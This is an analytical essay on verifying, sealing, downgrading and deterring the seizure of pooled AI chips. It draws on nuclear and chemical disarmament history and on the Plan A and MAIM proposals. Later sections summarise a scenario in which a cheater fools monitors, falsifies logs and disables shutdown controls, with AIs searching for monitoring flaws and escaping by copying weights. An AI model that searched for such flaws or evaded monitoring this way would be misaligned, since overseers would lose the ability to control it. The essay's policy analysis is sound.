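Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* proposes tougher tests, in which the company would build the equipment and a government-funded institute would try to defeat it under a test plan the company couldn't see in advance. They would publish the results even if the equipment failed. One target is to estimate an H100's computing from its power use to within 10 percent. Meeting it would be useful, but at a site with 100,000 chips, a 10 percent error would equal the work of 10,000 chips. The independent test plan may prove more valuable than the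 target, because most of the published disguises so far came from the researchers who built the detectors.

If governments kept the chips sealed until monitoring was ready, a two-year wait would cost the owners of the reference stock about $41 billion in lost rent at the March 2026 price, or about $24 billion if rents fell by a factor of 1.8 each year. Even the lower figure is about what the chips are worth. Supervised use keeps most of the chips' value only if governments let them run under imperfect monitoring at first or develop the monitoring equipment before signing an agreement.

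### Fewer sites, but a more valuable target

Consolidating the chips would make nearly all of these methods easier to use. The reference stock would fill either ten sites of 100,000 chips or 62,500 clusters of 16 chips. At ten sites, inspectors could work in permanent teams and guard their instruments around the clock.

Uniform hardware would also help. A classifier that Kimpson fitted to recordings that followed Gargiulo and Kulp's design on the same chip caught only 0.6 percent of one kind of hidden training and misclassified all the permitted prompt-reading as training. Monitors may therefore need to be fitted to the work they will watch. Operators could make this simpler by running a short list of approved models, but that would make the facility less useful to customers. Kimpson didn't measure how much more recording a longer list would require.

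Pooling chips also creates a single valuable target, because a secure room for re-running work would handle model weights and customers' data from the whole site. Cankaya reports that participants at the Berkeley workshop saw transferring confidential information into such rooms as a key challenge, and worried that monitoring equipment might give attackers new ways in. If every facility used the same equipment, one flaw could affect them all. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without help. This is a strong reason to protect the monitoring equipment as carefully as the chips.

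Using several independent methods would reduce this risk, since an attacker would have to defeat all of them at once. For example, the inspectors' own power probe, a record of network traffic and a guard at the door fail for different reasons. However, more methods mean more equipment to maintain and more alarms to investigate.

### Compared with witnessing destruction

Inspectors who witness destruction might first switch on a sample of the chips to confirm that they are real. If two inspectors spent five minutes on each chip, certifying the reference stock would take about 83 person-years, or five months for 200 people. The thousand inspectors assumed earlier for supervised use would work 4,000 person-years over four years, nearly 50 times as much, and supervision would continue for as long as the chips ran.

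The risk that monitoring fails also grows over time. If there were a 1 percent chance each month of a serious, unnoticed lapse in monitoring, the chance of at least one lapse would be 38 percent over four years and 70 percent over ten. Most lapses would probably do no harm, because the operator would have to be ready to cheat at that moment to exploit them. A mistake during destruction usually affects only the chips involved, although inspectors might never learn of it.

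Checking that stored chips are present and switched off takes much the same skills as witnessing destruction, but inspectors must apply them for years instead of once. Checking what running chips compute is a different kind of task, and none of the tests on real chips described here covered a working cluster. Governments could therefore seal the surrendered chips first, then wait until an independent team has tried and failed to deceive the monitors before reopening sites one at a time, starting with small groups of chips connected by slow links.

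## What happened to weapons material that was converted, sealed or destroyed: case histories

Sealing surrendered chips until the monitors have passed independent tests works only if the seals hold. Nobody has yet sealed AI chips under a treaty, but governments have been converting, sealing and destroying weapons material since the early 1990s. Russia sold the uranium from about 20,000 warheads to American power companies. North Korea broke the seals on its used reactor fuel and, by its own account, had extracted the plutonium about six months later.

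### How Russia turned warheads into reactor fuel

Natural uranium is less than 1 percent uranium-235, reactor fuel is 3 to 5 percent, and weapons uranium is more than 90 percent. After the Soviet Union broke up, American officials worried that someone would steal weapons uranium from Russia or put it back into bombs. In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of it over 20 years, on condition that Russia diluted it first.

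GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, describes how Russia diluted uranium from weapons. Russian workers cut the weapon parts into metal fragments, heated them to make an oxide, removed impurities and combined the oxide with fluorine to make a gas. This gas then mixed in pipes with a much larger stream of uranium gas containing up to 1.5 percent uranium-235. The mixture travelled in cylinders by rail to St. Petersburg and then by ship to the United States.

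By the end of 1998, 51 tonnes of weapons uranium had become 1,487 tonnes of reactor uranium, or about 29 tonnes for each original tonne. Mixing one tonne of uranium containing 90 percent uranium-235 with 28 tonnes containing 1.5 percent produces uranium with about 4.5 percent, which is suitable for a power station.

American electricity customers paid for most of this. USEC, a company the government owned at first, bought the diluted uranium and sold it to utilities. Centrus' *Megatons to Megawatts*, a summary by USEC's successor, puts the price of the enrichment at more than $8 billion, or more than $12 billion including the natural uranium that Russia received in return. UPI's *Last of defused Russian nuclear bombs headed to U.S. energy plants* (2013) puts the benefit to Russia's economy at $17 billion. The difference may come from the natural uranium, which Russia sold separately. Even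 $17 billion is less than the $21 billion to $26 billion that the reference stock of chips would be worth.

Centrus also says the program cost taxpayers nothing, but the US Department of Energy spent about $44 million on monitoring between 1994 and 1998 and planned to spend another $45 million over the next three years.

The last shipment arrived in December 2013, after more than 250 deliveries. According to World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes*, the fuel supplied nearly 10 percent of American electricity over 15 years. That is plausible for the busiest years, but the program's average share was probably closer to 8 percent. It delivered more than 14,000 tonnes of fuel in about 18 years, while American reactors load roughly 2,000 tonnes a year and produce about a fifth of the country's electricity.

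### What each side could check

American monitors first visited a Russian plant in February 1996, eight months after deliveries began. About a third of the uranium shipped through 1998 left Russia before the checks were in place at each plant. American officials accepted this because they wanted the material diluted and out of the country quickly. That reasoning doesn't apply to chips, because diluting uranium reduced the danger even when nobody was watching, while a chip that runs without monitors is as dangerous as before.

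By 1999, monitors could visit three of the four Russian plants up to six times a year, for up to five days at a time, with 30 working days' notice. At the fourth, in the closed city of Novouralsk, two to four Americans staffed a permanent office and could enter every day. They put seals on containers, copied accounting records and watched Russian technicians operate American detectors. Russia never let monitors into the plants where it dismantled warheads, so they could confirm that weapons-grade uranium went into the process but not that it came from a warhead.

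American laboratories also built an instrument to continuously measure the uranium flowing through the blending pipes, with a 20 percent tolerance on quantity. It arrived two years late. In mid-1999 only one of the three blending plants had it, and it wasn't yet in routine use there. Russia had agreed to the instrument and other stronger checks in October 1996 in return for a $100 million advance on future deliveries.

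Russia also had monitoring rights, and its officials visited American plants seven times from 1996 to 1998 to make sure that the uranium became fuel and didn't go into new weapons. According to Thomas (2013), in *Update on HEU Downblending in Russia*, these rights continued until the last of the uranium had left the American fuel plants. Russia could then make a final visit to each plant, and had 75 days after receiving the last records to ask questions.

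The worst interruption came when Russia's export company suspended deliveries from August 1998 to March 1999, partly because the two sides couldn't agree on a price for the natural uranium. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* report on the implications of the purchase found that deliveries were about 19 tonnes behind schedule at the end of 1999. Russia resumed deliveries because it still wanted the income. An owner of pooled chips who depended on rent would have a similar reason to keep them in the pool, as long as the rent continued.

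### How permanent dilution is

Engineers can reverse the dilution by enriching the uranium again. They measure the effort in separative work units. The Department of Energy counts 25 kilograms of weapons uranium per warhead, and producing that much from natural uranium takes about 4,800 units if the waste stream contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. Recovering the same amount by separating 740 kilograms of the diluted Russian fuel back into its two original streams takes only about 900.

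Down-blending alone is easier to reverse than it sounds, since it undoes only about a fifth of the enrichment work. About 5,000 of the simplest Iranian centrifuges, each doing roughly one separative work unit a year, could re-enrich enough of the down-blended uranium for one bomb in a little over two months. The conversion became permanent because Russia shipped the fuel to the United States, where Russia could no longer reach it, and American reactors then consumed most of the uranium-235.

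### The plutonium agreement

The United States and Russia tried something similar with plutonium. In 2000 each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, together enough for about 17,000 weapons (Reif 2016, *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement*). Engineers can't make plutonium unusable in weapons by diluting it, as they can with uranium, because almost any mixture of its common isotopes will still work in a bomb. The two governments therefore planned to mix it with uranium, burn it in reactors and leave what remained inside highly radioactive used fuel.

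By 2015, the Department of Energy put the full cost of turning the American half of the plutonium into fuel at $51 billion, three times the original estimate, as Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2016) reports. The Obama administration chose instead to mix the plutonium with an inert material and bury it in New Mexico, which would cost $17 billion.

The agreement required the United States to burn its plutonium in reactors, so diluting and burying it instead needed Russia's consent. Russian president Vladimir Putin objected that engineers could dig up the diluted plutonium and purify it again. *Russia raises concerns about changes in U.S. plutonium disposition plan* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2016) quotes him as saying that the United States would keep its "breakout potential". The Department of Energy answered that recovering the buried plutonium would take prohibitive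 effort and money.

Lyman and von Hippel (2016), in *Dealing with Russia's Concerns about the Isotopics of Disposed Plutonium*, found little technical merit in Russia's objection. Russia planned to burn its own plutonium in a fast reactor, which would leave plutonium that was no longer weapons-grade but could still be used in a weapon, and it intended to separate that plutonium from the used fuel later. Lyman and von Hippel suggested that the United States could meet the objection cheaply by blending in a few tonnes of plutonium from civilian reactors, such as a Japanese-owned stock stranded in Britain.

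Russia suspended the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement in October 2016. Its conditions for returning included an end to American sanctions and fewer American troops in eastern NATO countries. It withdrew in October 2025. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) points out that the agreement had never legally entered into force, because Russia never published its ratification law. A 2016 Russian decree still appears to bar military use of the 34 tonnes of plutonium, but another decree could lift the ban.

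The American plan also changed again, so that within a decade the same plutonium went from future fuel to waste and back to future fuel. The first diluted plutonium reached New Mexico in 2022. IPFM's *US Department of Energy makes plutonium available to industry* (2025) reports that a presidential order of May 2025 ended most of that program and that the government offered 19.7 tonnes to industry. In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) was negotiating with five companies that hoped to use nearly 20 tonnes in advanced reactors or research.

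The plutonium case differed from the uranium case mostly because of cost. Diluted uranium was worth more than $12 billion to its buyers, so the trade continued through several years of poor relations between the two governments. Converting plutonium only cost money, so neither government had much to lose by stopping when relations worsened. Supervised chips would be profitable, like the uranium, for their first few years.

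### Chemical weapons plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, required its members to destroy the plants that had made chemical weapons. A government could ask to convert a plant to peaceful work instead, but only "in exceptional cases of compelling need", according to the text of Article V on the legal website Lewik. Fourteen countries declared 97 plants. They destroyed 74 and converted 23, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, which says inspectors were still monitoring seven of the converted plants.

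The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, published the rules for converting weapons plants in an annex to the convention, *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*. The owner first had to destroy all the specialized equipment and remove every building feature that distinguished the site from an ordinary chemical plant. After that, the plant was not allowed to make or use the chemicals on the convention's two most restrictive lists. A government that wanted a conversion had to justify it, including the economic need for it, and explain how it would ensure the plant was not kept ready to make weapons again.

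Governments that kept a plant's value by converting it had to give inspectors access to every part of it, at any time, for ten years afterward. The organization's governing council then decided whether to continue inspections. At a destroyed plant, inspectors confirmed the destruction, removed their instruments and left.

The annex also has a rule for plants that governments temporarily converted to destroy chemical weapons. Restarting weapons production at such a plant had to take at least as long as it would at a plant that was closed and under maintenance. Negotiators could set a similar minimum time for restoring altered chips, without having to prove that the alteration was irreversible.

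### North Korea's fuel rods

In 1994 North Korea removed about 8,000 used fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon. The rods held an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for roughly five bombs. Under an agreement with the United States that October, North Korea froze its reactor and the plant that could extract the plutonium. American technicians later packed the rods into steel canisters in a cooling pond, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored them with seals and cameras.

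In return, an American-led group was to supply fuel oil and build two power reactors that were less suited to making weapons material, with a target date of 2003. North Korea was to give up the rods during construction, but construction ran years late, and the rods were still in the pond when the agreement broke down. Scher and colleagues would likewise offer hesitant countries access to AI infrastructure to persuade them to join. If that access came late, an aggrieved owner could still have its sealed chips.

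In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and soon afterwards the fuel oil shipments stopped. In December North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered out the inspectors, who left on December 31. North Korea later announced that it had finished reprocessing all the rods by the end of June 2003. The American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker visited in January 2004 and found the pond empty. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

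The seals and cameras worked, and inspectors knew within days what was happening. Other governments then had months to act before the plutonium was ready, and they chose diplomacy. The freeze also had a lasting effect, because two much larger reactors sat unfinished through those eight years and North Korea never completed them.

### Three approaches in one deal with Iran

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran applied several methods to one country's program, so it is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Iran removed about 13,000 of its 19,000 centrifuges and stored them under IAEA seals and cameras. It took out the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium, and filled the openings with concrete. It also shipped more than 11 tonnes of enriched uranium material to Russia in exchange for natural uranium. The agreement capped its remaining stock at 300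 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in gas form.

The United States withdrew in May 2018. Iran stayed within the main limits for another 14 months and then began to break them in stages.

In 2019 Iran began reinstalling advanced centrifuges that it had removed under the 2015 nuclear deal, and it later built many more. It started enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. Reaching 60 percent takes most of the work needed to get to weapons grade.

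The uranium Iran shipped to Russia never returned, but Iran replaced it. By May 2025 Iran had more than 9 tonnes of enriched uranium, including over 400 kilograms at 60 percent. Shipping the material abroad delayed Iran only while the limits on centrifuges held. Similarly, destroying chips causes little delay if the factories keep running.

The Arak reactor was the only one of the three that Iran didn't bring back into use. The concrete was only part of the reason. The head of Iran's atomic agency said in 2019 that Iran had secretly bought duplicates of the tubes it had to fill with concrete. Iran also had little reason to hurry with the reactor, because its centrifuges were a faster route to weapons material. The reactor was still unfinished when Israel bombed it in June 2025.

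Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in the same month. The bombs destroyed centrifuges, whose locations inspectors knew, but inspectors lost track of the uranium. In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it still couldn't verify the stock. It estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent just before the attacks.

### Libya's equipment

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear program. The following month an American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of documents, uranium gas and centrifuge parts to Tennessee, and a ship took most of the rest in March. Libya was still buying equipment when it made the announcement and had never assembled a working enrichment plant.

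Libya kept none of the equipment's value and could not have restarted its weapons program without a new supplier. Nobody learned how long that would take, because rebels backed by NATO air power overthrew Muammar Gaddafi's government in 2011. North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a reason to keep their weapons. A government asked to destroy its chips might draw the same conclusion and prefer a sealed stock that it could recover.

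| Case | Value kept | Reversibility | Time to reuse | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian uranium, diluted and sold | Over $12 billion | Re-enrichment, until a reactor burns it | About 2 months per bomb with 5,000 simple centrifuges | Complete in 2013 |
| US and Russian plutonium | None yet; disposal costs billions | Disputed | Unknown | Russia withdrew in 2025; US seeking buyers |
| Chemical plants, converted | Buildings and ordinary equipment | New specialized equipment needed | Unknown | 23 converted, against 74 destroyed |
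| North Korean rods, sealed | None for civilian use | Full | About 6 months | Plutonium extracted; bomb test in 2006 |
| Iranian centrifuges, stored | The machines | Full | Months | Reinstallation from 2019 |
| Arak core, filled with concrete | The rest of the reactor | New core needed | Never tested | Unfinished when bombed in 2025 |
| Iranian uranium, shipped out | Natural uranium in exchange | New enrichment needed | Under 6 years for a similar amount | Replaced by 2025 |
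| Libyan equipment, shipped out | None | New supplier needed | Never tested | Program never resumed |

### How far these cases can be trusted

These cases are not a random sample. North Korea and Iran are famous because their agreements collapsed, while the thousands of seals that stay intact each year go unreported. South Africa has stored the uranium from its dismantled bombs under IAEA inspection since the early 1990s without returning it to military use. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the strongest system used for each type of nuclear agreement. Weaker early systems repeatedly missed secret sites.

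That record measures how well inspectors detected violations, but it gives little evidence of whether anyone stopped them. Inspectors in North Korea detected the broken seals at once, yet the country still built a bomb. The record also wouldn't include any violation that stayed secret.

The Russian success also came in unusually good conditions. Russia needed money badly in the 1990s and had far more weapons uranium than it could use. American officials estimated its stock at 1,270 tonnes at the end of 1994, and after giving up 500 tonnes it still had enough for many thousands of warheads. An agreement that covered nearly all AI chips would require each country to give up much more than its surplus.

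The seals on Iraq's stored uranium mostly survived more than a decade of hostility under Saddam Hussein, including four years when weapons inspectors were largely absent. But looters reached the storage site in the chaos after the 2003 invasion. Sealed chips could be lost the same way without any party to an AI agreement cheating.

### Which case a supervised chip resembles

Anyone who wanted to use the diluted Russian uranium in weapons again would have needed an enrichment plant, but someone could misuse a supervised chip just by changing its software. In this respect, the chip is more like North Korea's sealed fuel rods, which were still intact and dangerous.

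North Korea's fuel rods were in some ways safer than pooled chips would be. North Korea needed about six months to extract the plutonium and then more than three years to test a bomb. In theory, 100,000 pooled chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP of training in 23 days, and their owner could use the resulting model immediately. Other governments would have far less time to react than they had in 2003.

Chips also lose their commercial value faster than they stop being dangerous. Plutonium from rods that sat in a pond for eight years was still just as usable in weapons. If rents fell by a factor of 1.8 each year, a chip sealed for eight years would earn less than 1 percent of its original rent, but it could still train models. After long storage, a chip could therefore still need guarding even if it was no longer worth keeping.

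Wear is the closest equivalent in chips to the burning of nuclear fuel. If the agreement allowed no replacements, the pooled chips would wear out while serving customers, much as the Russian uranium was used up in American reactors.

Another part of the Russian program would be easier to copy. Russia couldn't take back the diluted uranium because it had been shipped to the United States. Chips could likewise go to data centers outside their owner's country. The owner could still use them over the network, but would have to attack another state to seize them. Governments would be reluctant to let their companies' data go abroad, though.

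### Would a permanent downgrade be the true counterpart?

In principle, an irreversible downgrade would remove a chip's dangerous use and leave a product to sell, as dilution did for uranium. Plants converted under the chemical weapons rules had their specialized equipment removed and kept their walls and ordinary pumps. This is difficult to do with an AI chip because it trains and runs models with the same circuits, so there is no specialized part to remove.

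Slowing the arithmetic tenfold would stretch the 23-day run on 100,000 chips to 230 days, but it would also cut the maximum load a busy data center could serve by about the same factor.

Limiting the links between chips separates the two uses better. Nvidia has already tried a mild version to meet American export rules. It sold Chinese customers the H800, an H100 whose direct links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model in under two months, in a training run roughly three times the size the draft agreement would allow. Its engineers rewrote their software to work around the slower links.

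A much deeper cut in bandwidth might work. Suppose engineers permanently reduced each H100's connection to its host computer from 16 data lanes to one, about 4 gigabytes a second, but didn't change the links among the eight chips in a server. Loading a 500-gigabyte model onto the server would take about 16 seconds, which inference customers would barely notice. A training run that had to exchange that much data over those connections at every five-second step would run about four times slower.

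But engineers are also finding ways to exchange data less often. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers described a training method called DiLoCo that needed about 500 times less communication in their tests. The test models were far smaller than today's frontier models, so how well the method would work in a large breakout is uncertain. Even so, a fourfold slowdown provides little permanence when it depends on the violator using ordinary training methods.

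Attempts to make such limits last have had mixed results. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that slowed themselves down when they detected cryptocurrency mining. Within a month the company accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model, and by May 2022 mining software had defeated it on most of the others. Owners of some AMD processors sold in 2009 found that they could switch disabled cores back on with a motherboard setting.

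Physical fuses work better. Chipmakers routinely disable part of a chip at the factory, often because it has a defect. The H100 version that most data centers use has 132 of its 144 processing blocks working, and nobody has publicly shown how to turn the others back on. Fuses can also be burned after a sale. The Nintendo Switch game console burns fuses inside its Nvidia chip during updates to stop owners from returning to old software. The fuses stay burned, but hobbyists got around them by loading software that doesn't check them. A fuse that physically cuts a circuit would be much harder to evade than one that only stores information for software to check.

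Existing AI chips may have no spare fuse in the right place, so engineers might have to alter them physically, perhaps by cutting connections on the module that carries the chip. None of the proposals to downgrade chips includes a test of this. Scher and Thiergart propose isolating groups of 128 chips with external equipment, which an owner could replace after expelling the inspectors.

Proving that a change is irreversible may not be necessary. The chemical weapons rule suggests setting a minimum time for reversing it instead. While chip factories keep running, a violator that secured 1 percent of world output would need about 81 days to collect 100,000 chips. If a skilled technician needed one day to restore each downgraded chip, 1,000 technicians would need 100 days to restore the same number. The downgrade would therefore delay that violator about as long as destroying the chips would.

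Downgrading chips works only if each one has to be repaired separately, as when a connection is cut on each of a hundred thousand chips. A software lock fails on every chip once somebody finds the flaw, as happened with the limits on cryptocurrency mining. If governments also closed the factories, the downgrade would have to last for years to match destruction, and nobody has evidence that any change to a working chip would last that long.

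Before any agreement is signed, engineers could alter a hundred H100s and measure how much inference work the chips could still do. A separate team, with the equipment of a well-funded state laboratory, would then try to restore them and record the hours spent on each chip. At mid-2026 list prices, the chips would cost at most about $4 million.

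## Whether a threat of destruction can protect a shared facility: strategic arguments

A downgrade would slow down someone who already held the chips, but governments also need to discourage anyone from taking them. Plan A would do this through the threat that each side could destroy the other's data centers if the other side cheated. The chips would keep earning money, and nobody would destroy them unless the agreement failed.

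### Who might seize the chips

The host state has the easiest access to a monitored facility because it controls the roads, the police and the power supply. It could expel the inspectors and run the chips itself. The home state, where the chips' owners are based, could do the most with the chips because it usually has the engineers who know how to use them. An outside power might send troops to capture the chips, or bomb them to keep others from using them. Insiders, such as the operator's engineers or the guards, wouldn't need to take the building.

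Insiders would struggle to complete a large training run on their own. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 23 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so they would have to deceive the inspectors for weeks or find a government to protect them. They could do more damage in a short time by copying a model's weights, or by disabling the monitoring equipment just before a government seized the facility. The risk from insiders is much the same at any site, but the choice of site greatly affects what governments can do.

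| Site | Host state | Chips' home state | Outside power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home state's own territory | Same government as the home state | Can expel inspectors and start at once | Would have to attack the home state |
| Rival's territory | Can take the chips | Would have to attack its rival | Would have to attack the rival |
| Third country next to the rival | Can take the chips, but would anger both sides | Would have to send troops a long way | The rival can arrive quickly |

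Scher and colleagues would leave most large data centers where they are, which makes them easiest for the home state to seize. Moving the chips abroad makes them harder for the home state to seize but easier for someone else.

A shared site would also tempt some states more than others. Forethought puts the split of computing power before Plan A's deal at 80 percent American, 8 percent Chinese and 12 percent for the rest of the world. If the reference stock were held at one site in those proportions, capturing all of it would multiply China's share by 12.5 but increase the United States' share by only a quarter. Keeping each country's chips at separate sites would reduce what a state could gain by capturing one, but inspectors would have more places to guard.

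### Placing and exposing data centers

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a theory of deterrence proposed in 2025. Its proponents argue that a state making a bid for dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, perhaps by hacking the data center at first and bombing it as a last resort. If every major power can do this to the others, none gains much by trying. The proponents think this could be stable if governments maintain it, and they advise governments to tell one another in advance how they would escalate, to build data centers far from cities, and to let rivals see what happens inside.

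A monitored facility could follow this advice fairly easily. It would already have foreign inspectors, so rivals would be less likely to bomb it out of mistaken fear about what was happening there. A remote site would also inconvenience customers little, since a data center 10,000 kilometers away adds only about a tenth of a second to each answer.

But a facility left exposed to attack is also easier to seize, because anyone who knows its layout well enough to bomb it can also plan to capture it. Some critics of MAIM would instead harden data centers and spread them out to make them more difficult to attack. For surrendered chips that seems a mistake, because a hardened site would protect whoever held it, including a government that had just expelled the inspectors.

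MAIM also relies on governments knowing when to act. Progress in AI research is gradual and hard to measure from outside, unlike a missile launch, which is a single event that both sides can recognize.

### Mongolia, Canada and the "continue" messages

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi describes Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction as a version of MAIM. The main difference is that the two governments would agree on the threat beforehand and build their data centers to make it easy to carry out.

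Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explained the arrangement in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026. American companies would build their new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada, next to the United States. Every new chip would also need regular coded messages from the rival government to keep working, so chips in Mongolia would stop if China stopped sending the messages, and chips in Canada would stop if the United States did.

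If the United States broke the agreement by starting a rapid, automated push toward superintelligence, China would first protest and make threats. If that failed, it would stop sending messages to the chips in Mongolia. If American engineers had found a way to run the chips without the messages, Chinese troops could occupy the data centers, and Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips rather than let anyone capture them. The United States would presumably do the same to the Chinese data centers in Canada. Each country would then have only its chips in cold storage, which are not at risk under the arrangement.

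Kokotajlo wants the sites abroad because an attack on the owner's territory could start a world war. Many American data centers are in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, and China could destroy them only with missiles. He would combine the sites with the messages because people object to each for different reasons. Some think Americans would never put their data centers in Mongolia, and others think politicians would distrust a technical switch that someone might secretly defeat.

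If each message kept the chips running for a week, the reference stock could perform 10²⁶ FLOP before the message expired, since that would take 2.3 days. An interval of one day between messages would limit it to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But a shorter interval would also make it easier for a cut cable to shut down a data center whose operators had done nothing wrong.

The messages also wouldn't stop the government that sends them from capturing the chips. If Chinese troops took the chips in Mongolia intact, China could keep sending the messages to keep them running. If the chips needed a message from both governments, the United States could switch off stolen chips remotely.

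Neither kind of message would work on surrendered chips at first, because secure controls for existing chips are about three to seven years away by the estimates Scher and colleagues use. Until then, the threat would depend on being able to reach the site with troops or missiles.

### Whether anyone would host them

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than governments with interests. Friedman expects host countries to bargain over sovereignty, security guarantees and access to technology, and adds that making data centers vulnerable doesn't necessarily create stability. Kyle Corbitt, whom thezvi quotes, can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers, especially if China chose Canada because the United States could easily attack them there.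 thezvi doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the plan, as long as the economics work.

Kokotajlo answers that the two governments could pick other countries. He thinks plenty would volunteer, because a host could destroy the data centers itself, which would give it influence over how AI develops. Mongolia, which has no AI industry, might also ask to own some of the data centers.

That makes hosting more attractive, but it gives another government the power to seize or destroy the chips. A surrendered stock would at least need fewer hosts than Plan A's growing stock. The reference stock would fill ten sites of 100,000 chips each, so negotiators could look for a few willing governments instead of persuading voters to accept thousands of new data centers.

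### Why growth makes a collapse more dangerous

Tom Davidson's July 2026 essay for Forethought focuses on what would happen if the threat failed. Plan A aims to prevent an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do AI research faster. The plan would hold back algorithms from about 2030 but keep adding chips. Davidson calls the growing stock "dry tinder" because it would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the agreement collapsed.

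The figures come from Plan A's own supplement. The world's computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, which multiplies it roughly 100 times by the start of 2033. It then grows fivefold for one more year and by about 1.3-fold to twofold a year from 2034 to 2040, which multiplies it by roughly 100 again. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power speeds up an intelligence explosion about fivefold:

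*speed-up = 5ⁿ, where n is the number of tenfold increases*

A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so the explosion would run 25 times as fast in 2033. By 2040 there would have been four steps, making it roughly 600 times as fast (5⁴ = 625). The table applies the rule to an explosion that would have taken one year at the 2030 level of computing power. The last three rows extend it to a stock that stays level or shrinks.

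| Computing power compared with the start | Speed of the explosion | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times (Plan A in 2040) | 625 times | 14 hours |
| 100 times (Plan A in 2033) | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 1 year |
| One-fifth (after four years, if the original stock wears out evenly over five) | One-third | 3 years |
| One-tenth (governments destroy 90 percent) | One-fifth | 5 years |

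The 14-hour figure is hard to believe because some research steps take a fixed time, and extra chips can't shorten an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. The rule could also be wrong in the other direction, since nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. Still, it would be surprising if 10,000 times as many chips made little difference, and even a few months would be dangerously short.

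Chips are only part of what could fuel a fast intelligence explosion. Under Plan A, companies would publish their new algorithms, and governments would decide which ones were too dangerous to use. A cheater could adopt all the banned algorithms at once. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would also gain enough computing power for a fast intelligence explosion, and any of them might start one for fear that another would do it first.

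### Noticing in time and striking in time

If an intelligence explosion took a day, a warning that arrived after three days would be useless. Davidson describes how a cheater might defeat the monitoring equipment, start the explosion in secret, and continually copy the new weights and research to a safe place. Meanwhile it would prepare to defend its own data centers and to destroy the other side's as soon as the other side noticed. Even a successful strike on the cheater would then leave it ahead in the race to rebuild. The cheater might also have millions of AIs, each as capable as a human expert, searching for flaws in the monitoring. Davidson therefore suggests that AIs everywhere should have safeguards that stop them from doing this.

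Kokotajlo's main defense is publicity. Plan A's research data centers would publish logs of their work in real time for rival companies and foreign governments to read. He contrasts this with monthly audits, which would give a cheater a month between visits. Published logs would work well against a company that tried something reckless in its normal research, but less well against a government that falsified them, as Davidson's cheater does first.

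Plan A also has some protection against copying. Astral Codex Ten says the network connections would be so slow that stealing a model's weights over them would take decades, and that guards would search people for storage devices. Those measures are mainly meant to stop an AI from escaping, and a government that controlled the guards could still carry the weights out.

A pooled stock of today's size would allow more time. A large run on 100,000 chips would take weeks, so inspectors who missed it on the first day might still catch it by other means on the fifth.

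The strike could fail even after a prompt warning. Davidson imagines the cheater disrupting the other side's military, flying in troops to protect the data centers and secretly disabling the shutdown controls. Plan A could reduce this risk by forbidding the United States and China each to keep forces near its own data centers or their host country. Mongolia suits this well because it borders only China and Russia, so American reinforcements would have to fly over one of them.

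A third major power would make the threat harder to carry out. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers would have to be near the United States and some near China. The United States could no longer destroy all of them and would have to rely on China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could also start an intelligence explosion together that the United States couldn't stop. This problem is smaller for surrendered chips, because the rest of the world combined had only 12 percent before the deal.

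### The choice to strike or race

Davidson worries most about a government that could destroy the cheater's data centers but chooses not to. Nuclear deterrence works because the United States won't launch missiles at Russia if it expects Russia to retaliate. By the same reasoning, China shouldn't destroy American data centers, because the United States would then destroy China's. But Plan A depends on China being willing to destroy them anyway.

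If the United States cheats in 2040, China can either destroy the American data centers and lose its own, or leave them alone and join the race. By then, according to figures Davidson takes from Plan A, the United States would have 35 percent of the world's running computing power, China 20 percent and other countries 45 percent. The chips in cold storage would match the levels before the deal, when the United States had 80 percent, China 8 percent and other countries 12 percent.

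| Result for China | Destroy the data centers | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese data centers | Lost | Kept |
| China's computing power against America's | About 1 to 10 | About 1 to 2 |
| American head start | Remains if the US copied its work out | Remains |
| Immediate damage to China's economy | Enormous | None |
| Speed of an intelligence explosion | Close to the speed before the deal | Up to about 600 times faster |

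Only the last row favors destruction. Cold storage makes the choice harder for China, because after a strike the two countries would fall back on stocks in which the United States has a tenfold advantage. China would strike only if it was convinced that a very fast race would probably end with AI systems out of human control. The condition is roughly this:

*strike if (fall in the chance of disaster) × (cost of disaster) > (cost to the striker)*

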